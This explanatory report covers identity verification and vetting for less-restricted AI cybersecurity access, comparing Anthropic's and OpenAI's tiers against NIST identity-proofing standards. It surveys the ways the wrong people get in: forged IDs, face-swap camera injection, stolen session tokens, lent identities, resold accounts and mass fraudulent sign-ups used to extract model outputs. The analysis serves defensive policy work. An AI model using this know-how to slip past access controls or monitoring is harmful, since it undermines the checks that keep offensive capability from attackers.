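# Identity verification, credentialing and vetting for trusted AI access in cybersecurity

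## What has to be decided before a security user gets fewer AI restrictions

Trusted access is the use of an AI model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, granted only to people and organisations the developer has vetted. Vetting is the whole process of deciding who qualifies, from confirming a name to checking again long after approval. The practice is new. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026) and now runs it as Daybreak. Anthropic ran two programmes of its own for about six months, then combined them in October into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026).

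Both companies have difficulty telling authorised testers from criminals, because the two can make the same request. For example, an organisation's mail server might run software with a published flaw, and a user might ask a model for working code to prove that the flaw gives control of the machine. Security workers call this validating an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain access. They do it because most organisations have more reported flaws than they can repair, and a demonstration shows which ones matter. A tester hired by the organisation for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, would make this request. So would a criminal who found the server while scanning the internet, and the criminal could easily claim to have the owner's written permission.

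A filter that reads only the words of a request can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who asks for the same thing, so it must refuse both or help both. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that safeguards on the company's general models block most cyber work because such work is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its strongest models' cyber abilities, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge.

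Refusing everyone also hurts defenders. By August 2026, many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said that responders at the AI company Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models during an incident there. Giving defenders access can bring large benefits. Partners in Project Glasswing, the earlier programme for organisations that secure critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's count, reported by Claims Journal.

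Developers look at the person as well as the prompt. OpenAI argued in April that risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access, as well as the model. Vetting users can produce false approvals, which let in applicants who will misuse the access, and false rejections, which turn away legitimate ones. It also gives the companies unusual power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, in a trade where advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure.

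### Five questions about an applicant

A reviewer has to determine who the applicant is, whom they work for, whether they are competent, whether the work is authorised, and whether they will stay trustworthy. Applicants tend to submit one set of documents to answer all five questions, which makes it easy to mistake good evidence on one for evidence on the rest.

Documents are most useful for confirming identity. Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is a particular real person, usually by comparing a government photo ID with a live picture of the applicant's face. A genuine document and a matching face nearly settle who the applicant is, but only for that day. Authentication is a separate task that checks at each login whether the user is still the person who passed proofing, and it can fail in different ways.

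A document can also show that an employer exists. A reviewer can look up a business registration number in a public register, and an account on the company's email domain loosely ties the applicant to the company. Banks have long made similar checks on customers' identity, ownership and sanctions status, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Registration papers are much weaker evidence of the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company regardless of whose name is on its papers, and they don't show what the company intends to do with a model.

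Applicants can document their competence with certificates, test reports and published vulnerabilities. These records help with vetting only indirectly, because skill is no evidence of good intent. An applicant who can show years of security testing probably does the job the access is meant for, and such a record takes effort to fake.

Authorisation separates the hired tester from the criminal in the mail server case, and a document can settle whether the tester has it, within narrow limits. A signed statement of work shows that one client agreed to tests on certain systems in certain weeks. Trusted access lasts much longer and covers many jobs, so a developer that approves a testing team in October has not seen the contract for the job in March. The developer mostly relies instead on attestation, a formal statement by the applicant that something is true, which the developer accepts without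 independent proof.

No document can establish whether a person will stay trustworthy, because even a clean background check covers only the past. Developers therefore keep the ability to detect misuse and respond to it. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

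### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide trusted access into tiers, each with its own permitted work and evidence requirements. The table shows the tiers as of early December 2026. The Anthropic rows follow the *Cyber Verification Program*. The OpenAI rows draw on the Daybreak overview and *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Evidence | Target for a decision |
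|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, sorting and validating flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; for organisations also legal name, address and registration number; a description of the work; attested login security | Two days |
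| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | The same business verification, plus proof of a testing team or firm (details below) and six attested security controls, background checks among them | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 | Authority to test such systems; an account of the work that Red Team Access does not allow; further attested controls; review together with the US government | None set |
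| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Sorting flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Adults, organisations, governments | No figure given | Individuals: identity check, paid plan, hardware security key. Organisations: business verification on request, planned uses, suitability review | No figure given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations only, with a few individual exceptions | No figure given | Separate approval with stronger verification; enforced single sign-on | No figure given |

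Neither company requires any of this for ordinary secure programming. Anthropic tells developers that its general models will review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts without special approval. Approval does not lift every limit. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in all three of its tiers.

Anthropic's demands rise most steeply between Defense and Red Team Access. A red team is a group authorised to imitate attackers against its own organisation or a client, and what such a team must show depends on what sort of applicant it is. An established testing firm needs one item in its own name:

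- a recent CVE credit, which is public acknowledgement as the finder of a flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue
- a listing as one of the bodies that assign numbers in that catalogue
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association
- a testing accreditation, such as the one from the industry body CREST

A smaller firm with none of these must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last twelve months. In-house teams have a third route, in which they must prove that their employer has a real security programme, for instance with a current audit certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a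 year. They must also name the team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and provide certificates, public research or a redacted report.

Most of this evidence addresses two of the five questions, those about the employer and its competence. Anthropic prefers sources that it can check for itself, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually will not be enough. This is sensible and makes the evidence on those two questions fairly solid. The evidence on authorisation and future conduct is much weaker. The smaller firm's redacted contract shows only that one past client agreed to one job. The in-house team's confirmation about advance approval and the statement that the organisation runs background checks on its people are both attestations. Anthropic learns that the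 checks take place, but not necessarily what they found.

OpenAI publishes much less about what it wants to see. An organisation may have to complete a business check through Persona, an identity-verification company, after which OpenAI makes its own "eligibility and suitability checks". For Red, the organisation's administrator begins by contacting an OpenAI account representative. The factors OpenAI says it weighs include the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This is hard to reconcile with the principles it set out in April, when it promised clear, objective criteria and said it wanted to avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access. Not publishing a list of evidence keeps impostors from learning what to collect, but it also leaves an honest two-person firm without guidance, and that firm has no account representative to ask. On balance, Anthropic's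 approach looks better, provided that the items on its list are hard to fake, which later sections examine one by one.

The rules also keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the three access levels that the company had for GPT-5.5 earlier in the year and replaced with Blue and Red in August. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a stronger specialised model, which Red approval does not by itself include. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of customers would get it at first, because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. Anthropic has since added Claude Mythos 5.2 to all its tiers. From 15 December, its Defense tier will also require phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the passwords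 that programs use to reach a model.

Buying through a cloud company does not exempt a customer from these requirements. Users who reach Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry must still link their cloud account and apply to Anthropic, and those who use Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval.

Vetting can shut out honest applicants who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says a technical fault in its verification led the company to remove access from a number of individual Blue users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, which helps a firm refused only because of a dead link but also makes it easier for anyone to learn what passes by applying repeatedly.

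### What approval is worth

How much care these decisions need depends on what the access unlocks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published when the Blue and Red tiers launched, reports an internal test of how often models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, getting past a login or raising a user's privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red organisations can use, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

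Blue access changes so little here because it removes only the filters that screen requests before the model answers. The model itself is still trained to refuse some requests, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to weaken that tendency. One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it with and without Blue access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused it, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

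OpenAI chose the requests from the kind of work Red exists for, so the 2.0% doesn't show how useful Blue is for analysing malware or checking a patch. The test also measures whether a model responds, not whether its answer works. The two models are much closer in skill. In ExploitBench, another of OpenAI's tests, a model has to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, and the general model with Blue access did best under the standard limit of 300 steps. OpenAI's own account puts GPT-5.6-Cyber behind on ExploitBench and on a test of finding and writing up flaws, although Poireault reported that it beat the other OpenAI models at every task.

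Red approval mainly removes refusals from a model that already has much of the skill. Safety then depends mostly on the decision to approve the person, because little is left in the model to limit the harm if that decision is wrong. Wrongly approving someone for Blue is also riskier than the 2.0% figure implies, given how well the Blue model did at building exploits in the benchmark.

The difference between the Blue and Red tiers has changed since August. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models, but only Red reduces them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender who wants fewer refusals on the newest models now has to pass Red's harder check.

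### How a wrong person gets in

There are five main ways for the wrong person to end up with access, and they defeat different checks.

One risk is that an applicant uses a false identity, by presenting a document that belongs to someone else or names a person who does not exist. Identity proofing is meant to prevent this.

Someone who steals or buys an account needs no false papers, because the developer has already vetted the original holder. Stricter checks on applications don't prevent this, since the application was honest. The defence is authentication, which is why OpenAI requires individual Blue users to have a physical security key. Theft also differs from sale in that the account holder will usually complain about a theft but not about a sale they made themselves.

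A real company with a hidden purpose is harder to catch, because only its stated reason for applying is false. Its registration is valid, its office exists and its staff have the certificates they list. It may be a front company, which somebody set up or is using to hide who is really acting, or a genuine testing business that does a little work on the side for a bad client. Most of the items on Anthropic's Red Team list would be true of either.

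Another risk is an insider at an honest organisation who is corrupt or has been recruited by an outsider. The developer may never have vetted this person. In Anthropic's Red Team tier, an approved organisation's administrator can add members of the named team, up to the limit of 75, without a new application, so the quality of the vetting depends on the employer's own hiring process.

In the last case, an honest user passes every check but changes later because of debt, a grievance, a new employer or pressure on their family. Even a perfect reviewer would have approved the application. Only rechecking users and monitoring their use could catch the change, and both start after the approval decision, which is what most of the published requirements cover.

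How likely each of these is depends on how much money, time and patience the person attempting it has. An opportunist has an evening and very little money, so almost any real check works. Asking for a passport and a live picture is enough trouble to send most opportunists elsewhere, and the two-day review for Defense Access probably stops many of the rest.

Organised criminals will pay for documents, accounts and people, up to roughly what they expect the access to earn. They cannot wait indefinitely for a return, so delay hurts them more than fees do. Requiring both a year-old registration and a recent client reference targets this weakness, whether by design or not.

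A state does not need to make a profit and can plan over years. It can pay real testers to earn real certificates, let a company build up real clients, and in some countries oblige a citizen or a firm to help. Such an adversary can fund whatever is needed to produce the listed evidence. Of the five ways to gain access, a false identity may be the least attractive to it, because a real identity with a hidden loyalty is safer.

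Asking whether a check can be beaten is useful only if we also ask who could beat it and what that would take. The one-year rule frustrates a criminal gang but hardly hinders a state. Honest applicants face the same burden, so the rule also keeps out a two-person testing firm founded last spring, unless the firm already has a CVE credit or an accreditation.

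## Confirming a person's identity and keeping the account in that person's hands

Proof of identity has the most settled rules of any part of vetting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes them for federal agencies and released the current edition, Special Publication 800-63-4, on 1 August 2025 (NIST, 2025). AI companies don't have to follow it, but it is a good standard for judging their checks because it specifies what an applicant must show and how often the software is allowed to be wrong.

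### From a document to an account

Identity proofing begins with a document. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sorts evidence into three strengths. A phone account or an employee card is FAIR, and a driving licence is STRONG. A document that carries digitally signed data, such as a passport with a chip, can be SUPERIOR. When an applicant submits a document, the provider knows only that the applicant has it, or a picture of it.

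The provider then tests both the document and the facts on it. Software looks for physical security features in a live image, or verifies the digital signature, which is much harder to forge. The provider also compares the name, date of birth and document number with the issuer's records or another credible source. Only the document test can catch a fake card that carries a real person's details, because those details will match the records, and neither test will catch a thief who uses a genuine stolen card.

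Matching a live face to the portrait on the document is meant to confirm that the person at the camera is the person pictured, not someone using a stolen document. A further check, presentation attack detection, looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a photograph, a mask or a screen.

Sanctions screening is part of KYC practice, not NIST's levels. The provider compares the applicant's name and date of birth with lists of people the government forbids it to deal with. Screening is reliable only if the earlier steps correctly confirmed the applicant's identity, because an impostor can pass by using the identity of someone who isn't on the lists.

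Finally, the provider binds the verified identity to an account. NIST wants the user to register a login device in the same protected session, or to confirm their identity again with a code or a second face comparison when they register it later. The provider must also send a notice of the proofing, with instructions for disputing it, to an address or phone number it has validated. The notice costs little to send, and it may be the first sign to a victim of identity theft that somebody is using their name.

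NIST grades the whole process at three identity assurance levels (IALs).

| Level | Evidence | How the applicant is tied to it | Where | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of any strength | Returning a code sent to a validated address is enough; face matching is optional | Remote or in person | The identity exists, and the applicant controls something connected with it |
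| IAL2 | One SUPERIOR piece, two STRONG, or one STRONG and one FAIR | Remotely, a check on every piece, by face comparison, a digital login or a posted code | Remote or in person | An impostor would need several good fakes or one excellent one |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | Face or other biometric comparison; the provider keeps a biometric sample | On site, with an agent in the room or on video at a controlled kiosk | The person who appeared is the person named, and the provider can recognise them later |

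IAL3 requires no more paperwork than IAL2, but the applicant has to appear at a place the provider controls, where nobody can feed a fake video into the camera. This would be impractical for Defense Access, which has a two-day target. It seems feasible for the 25 people in a Specialized Access team, yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists it as a requirement.

### What the two companies check

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* specifies that the photo ID must be the physical document. It accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, and refuses photocopies, screenshots and temporary paper IDs. Persona, the vendor that OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can look at them there, for instance when someone appeals. (Any such store can leak.)

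Under NIST's guidelines, a photographed driving licence counts as one piece of STRONG evidence, which is not enough for IAL2. A photographed passport counts no higher unless the verifier reads its chip. The larger weakness is that the selfie is optional. When Anthropic doesn't ask for one, none of the published steps ties the applicant to the ID, which even IAL1 requires. Persona may use other signals that Anthropic doesn't describe. Anthropic also refuses mobile driving licences, presumably to keep out doctored screenshots, although a signed digital licence is among the strongest evidence NIST recognises.

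OpenAI's individual route combines a government ID check, KYC identity checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI sensibly requires applicants to secure the account with a hardware key before verifying their identity, so the verified identity is tied to an account that is already hard to steal. Someone who loses approval because the security setup lapsed must prove their identity again.

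An applicant can pass Persona's identity check and still be refused. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April reported completing the check, then being told that the identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible. The user had opened a personal account because the work address did not qualify for the required security setting. OpenAI confirms that enterprise-managed accounts and accounts on a company's claimed domain cannot enrol in that setting. Some individual applicants therefore have to use a personal address, which removes one of the few easily checked signs of where they work.

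### How often the checks may be wrong

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* sets limits on the error rates of each automated step:

- Document software may accept up to 10% of false documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.
- Face matching may accept the wrong person once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person once in 100.
- Fewer than 7% of attempts to impersonate someone in front of the camera may succeed.

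These are maximum error rates, and good products presumably do better. If a product sat exactly at the limits and its errors were independent, an honest applicant would fail the document or face check 10.9% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about one time in nine. Providers therefore have to allow retries, which also help attackers. An attacker with a 7% chance per attempt would have a 52% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are more correlated than this calculation assumes, and a provider can count them, but a limit on retries still matters as much as the quality of the software.

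The one-in-10,000 figure probably matters least here, because it describes a stranger who happens to look like the person on the card. A deliberate impostor can put their own portrait on a forged document and then pass the face match. The weak point is the document check, which has a much looser limit. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media showed that it could pass the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with a $15 ID image from a site called OnlyFake. One success doesn't show how often such forgeries pass, but it does show that an opportunist could afford one.

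The 7% limit does not apply to camera injection, in which the attacker feeds a prepared video into the software in place of the camera feed, often using a face-swap program that puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head. NIST considers every kind of remote proofing, including live video calls, vulnerable to this in some way. It requires providers to look for virtual cameras, emulated phones and signs of manipulation in the file, and it requires agents on video calls to ask for random movements, such as passing an object in front of the face. It sets no maximum failure rate, but a provider must record how often its detector misses the fakes it was tested on and give that figure to any business customer who asks. OpenAI and Anthropic should ask Persona for the figure and publish it, because outsiders would learn more from it than from either company's current description.

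### North Korean workers and the people who lend them names

North Korea's remote IT workers have tried these methods on a large scale. They take jobs at foreign companies under other people's names and send the wages home, and some also steal data. The hiring checks they face are much like the vetting an AI developer does before granting access.

KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to spot deception, reported in July 2024 that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer. It had held four video interviews, compared the face on the screen with the photo in the application, checked references and run a background check. These checks found nothing wrong because the worker was using a valid identity stolen from an American, with a stock photograph altered by AI. On 15 July, the company's security software detected the worker's new laptop loading malware, and staff cut off the laptop's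 access within about half an hour. KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

KnowBe4 compared the applicant's face with a picture he had supplied. A check of a government document would have been harder to pass, though the stolen name and date of birth would have matched official records. KnowBe4 caught him only after hiring him, through a malware alert on the laptop it had given him. A developer that gives someone access to a model gets no such alert, so it has to recognise misuse from the requests themselves.

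In July 2025 a US judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for running a "laptop farm", a house full of employers' computers that the workers controlled from abroad. The Justice Department said the scheme defrauded 309 US companies, used 68 stolen identities and generated more than $17 million in revenue. In November 2025 the department announced five more guilty pleas in cases that affected more than 136 US companies.

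Three of those five defendants had lent the workers their own names. They kept the employers' laptops at home, and two took drug tests on the workers' behalf. One, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received about $3,450 and $4,500. The employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries. Another defendant, Oleksandr Didenko, supplied identities as a business, and prosecutors said he had managed as many as 871.

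Identity proofing has no step designed to catch someone who willingly lets another person use their identity. The document is genuine, the live face matches it, and the name is not on a sanctions list. NIST requires proofing agents to learn the signs of coercion, but this helps only when an agent is watching. A victim may not realize they are giving someone else the use of their identity. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a person who sends identity documents to an attacker posing as an employer.

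Developers can limit how often one person's documents can be used for verification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* described an earlier OpenAI rule under which each ID could verify only one organisation in 90 days. Such a limit hinders someone who needs hundreds of accounts but hardly affects a state that needs one, and $3,450 is no obstacle to a state or an organised gang. When a verified person lends out their access, identity proofing mostly gives the police a real name to start with.

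Ready-made accounts are cheaper still. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) surveyed shops that offer aged or identity-verified accounts. One asked about $3.20 for a TikTok account, and its products included versions that had passed China's real-name check. Another sold ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accounts alongside email addresses. The survey lists no trusted-access accounts, and some of the sellers' claims are surely false, but they show that "KYC-verified" is already a selling point.

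### The June 2026 order on nationality

A provider may know who a user is and still not know a fact that a rule depends on, such as the user's nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that day.

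It did so because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later put it. Most users of Fable 5 had never shown an identity document. Internet addresses and payment cards give some evidence of where a person is, but location doesn't establish citizenship. A driving licence generally doesn't establish it either, and a passport proves one nationality without ruling out a second.

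Confirming a person's identity was harder with business customers, because a company might call the model from an internal tool open to any employee, and Anthropic would see only the company's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to control such indirect use by foreign staff as well.

The government allowed a set of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Better selfie checks would not have shortened the 18-day disruption. A provider that expects rules about nationality has to record every user's nationality beforehand and get customers to vouch for the staff behind each shared account. Collecting that much personal data for a rule that may never return seems hard to justify outside the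 highest tiers.

### What a hardware key does

Identity proofing checks who a person is on one day, so authentication has to check at every later login that the same person is using the account. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website holds the public key, and the user's device keeps the private key and uses it to sign a new challenge at each login. The device signs only for the genuine site's address, so an attacker can't use a fake login page to collect anything reusable. Ordinary passkeys can sync between a phone and a laptop, but a hardware-bound passkey stays inside a small physical device, so an attacker who copies everything on the user's computer still doesn't have it.

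OpenAI twice moved the deadline for individual users to register a hardware key. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* gave 1 June 2026 for a first version of the rule, Biometric Update reported 1 September for the hardware requirement, and OpenAI finally set 1 October. The key must have current certification from the FIDO industry body, and it must identify its model at registration so that OpenAI can refuse weak ones. Two TrustKey models are currently ineligible. The Next Web put the price of a co-branded pair at $68, a modest cost for an honest user.

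The required setting, described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, also turns off passwords, text-message codes and recovery by email. This blocks the usual way around a strong login, which is persuading a helpdesk or phone company to reset it. A user who loses every key must enter a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot shorten the wait, and a user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

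Two gaps remain in the rule. OpenAI lets users keep a second passkey that syncs, so they must register the hardware key but don't have to log in with it. Account recovery also doesn't by itself end trusted access, even though the account may be changing hands at that point. A new face comparison at recovery would close the second gap but require storing more sensitive data. NIST's rules on keeping biometrics at IAL3 are partly meant to support this kind of check.

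A hardware key also can't stop its owner from willingly giving someone else access to the account. The owner can mail the key to a buyer, or leave it plugged into a computer that someone else controls remotely, much as happened in the laptop farms.

### Stolen sessions and API keys

Users don't want to touch a security key before every request, so after a login the site gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Anyone who copies a valid token can often continue the session without logging in. Programs use API keys, which work in much the same way. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that demanding the passkey for every call would break automated work, but not demanding it leaves room for session theft.

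Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* shows how much stolen login data is in circulation. Okta, which sells login security, analysed data that criminals gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to advertise their paid subscriptions. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and tokens from a computer, had taken the data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. One victim had installed a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV.

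The researchers found 561 distinct Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, about 7% of the total, and 164 of the tokens had not expired when the data came out. They also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them OpenAI's, but only 24 working API keys, which were for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

Okta's statement that most infected machines held AI-related tokens depends on counting Google tokens as AI-related. These were found on 4,144 machines, but they open every Google service, from email to Gemini. An unexpired token may also fail because the company has ended the session or accepts connections only from known addresses. In addition, people who download doctored games are a poor sample of security professionals. The figures show that tokens for AI accounts are commonly stolen, but not how many of them belong to trusted-access accounts.

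The remedies limit how long a token lasts or where it can be used. OpenAI's security setting shortens sessions, and the company accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, ties the token cryptographically to one computer. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add it too. Binding looks the most valuable of these, because a thief who acts quickly can use even a short session.

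Anthropic concentrates on API keys. Until the December change, its Defense tier accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and after the change it accepts no keys at all. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential. For the two higher tiers, the application checklist lists replacing keys every seven days, while the setup instructions for the developer console require turning them off. The stricter rule applies there, because a workspace stays inactive until it complies. Turning keys off is the better policy, because a week is plenty of time to build an exploit with a stolen key.

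### Resold access and mass sign-ups

Stolen AI access is resold at a discount. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who charge 70% to 90% less than the official price, and victims who discover the theft on their bills, which reached $25,000 for one software architect and nearly $1 million for an organisation. Other sellers open accounts in bulk to collect free credits. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines one called Poison Claude, which pooled accounts holding $100 in Amazon credits, passed its customers' requests through them, and charged 5% to 15% of the normal price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active.

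An AI video company with a free trial saw more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Kirk says this took one month, but the dates in Okta's technical write-up span three years, so the rate is uncertain. Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which it has not yet seen in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This requirement would stop bots more than people, for the reasons above.

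In the largest known case, from February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with ordinary customers' traffic, which made them harder to spot. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for student accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it said were the routes fraudsters used most.

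Identity proofing makes this kind of operation more expensive, but how much more depends on the quality of the check. At the $3.20 asked for that TikTok account, 24,000 accounts would cost about $77,000. If each account required a live face check and a hardware key, the buyer would need 24,000 willing people and 24,000 keys.

Someone who wants to resell trusted access needs only one approved account, and can send many customers' requests through it. OpenAI forbids resale and proxying, but identity checks at login would not reveal them, because the person logging in would be the one who was approved. Organisations face the same risk on a larger scale, as when people Anthropic had not vetted got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Signs of a shared account are requests at all hours, unrelated targets, and several languages and styles of work. A busy testing firm's account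 can look much the same, so it is important to know what sort of organisation is behind the account.

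## Confirming that an organisation exists and who owns it

Business verification starts with the company register, a state's or country's list of companies formed or licensed there. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2019) for Stripe, Inc., the payments company, lists a company number, a home state (Delaware), an office in San Francisco, an agent who receives legal papers, and the names of officers. Stripe filed it online for $15. The report gives a formation date of 28 September 2018, presumably when the Delaware company registered in Kentucky, but Stripe had been processing payments for years by then. A reviewer who required companies to be at least a year old could have rejected Stripe by relying on the Kentucky date.

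There are seven usual checks, and their value depends largely on whether anybody tested the fact before it entered the record.

| Check | What a good result proves | Who tested it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and registration number | A company with this number exists in this jurisdiction | The registry, which issued the number; it compares names only with others on its own list |
| Status | The company has not dissolved and is up to date with forms and fees | The registry, from its own files |
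| Address | Somebody there accepts mail | Usually nobody; it may be a formation agent's office |
| Email domain | The applicant can read mail sent to it | The developer, by sending a message; nobody has tied the domain to the registered company |
| Applicant's authority | Someone entitled to act for the company approved the application | Nobody, unless the reviewer reaches an officer through independently found contact details |
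| Beneficial owners | Whom the company names as its owners | Depends on the country; often nobody |
| Sanctions and ownership limits | None of the names given is on a list, and no barred owner declares a majority | The government vouches for its list, but the names come from the previous step |

Anthropic asks organisations for the first, third and fourth of these. To show authority, the owner or administrator of the Claude account must apply, which proves only that the applicant controls an account anyone can open. A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' behalf must submit a second application, with the name and title of a company officer who signs off. On the form in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants first state whether they are a government body or working for one. An earlier OpenAI check on organisations, described in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs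 a 'first step,' say analysts*, relied on one person's government ID, so it confirmed that person's identity but very little about the company.

### What company-formation agents ask their customers

A shell company has a legal identity but no staff or product. Most shell companies are lawful, such as those used as holding companies. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, wants authorities to be able to find the real owner of any company. In the past, few company registers collected that information, so in practice the agents who form companies for customers had to identify the owners.

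Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether agents who set up companies check their customers' identity. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they emailed 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need to provide. They assigned the emails at random. The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Sweden, those posing a corruption risk worked on government procurement in countries such as Uzbekistan, and those posing a terrorism risk worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.

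In 22% of replies, the agents asked for no identity document. The study's headline figure of 48% without proper identification also includes agents who would accept an uncertified copy. Rich countries did worse than tax havens. A customer would need about 8 enquiries to be offered an untraceable company in a rich country and about 25 in a tax haven. In the separate US sample, 41.5% of the agents who replied asked for no documents.

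The results by type of customer, outside that US sample, were as follows. The last column is a recalculation from the study's counts.

| Enquiry | Sent | No reply | Offered a company without ID | Required certified ID | Required certified ID, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |

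Findley and colleagues concluded that agents were less likely to demand certified documents when the corruption risk was obvious. That is true across all the emails sent, but mostly because fewer agents replied. Those who did reply demanded certified documents from risky customers about as often as from others. The researchers also doubted that agents were using silence to screen customers, because 91% of the international agents who had never replied also ignored a harmless follow-up. That explains most of the silence, but agents ignored risky customers 9 and 13 percentage points more often, and this difference must come from the content of the emails. Some agents evidently noticed the risk and didn't reply, but a determined customer can write to the next agent.

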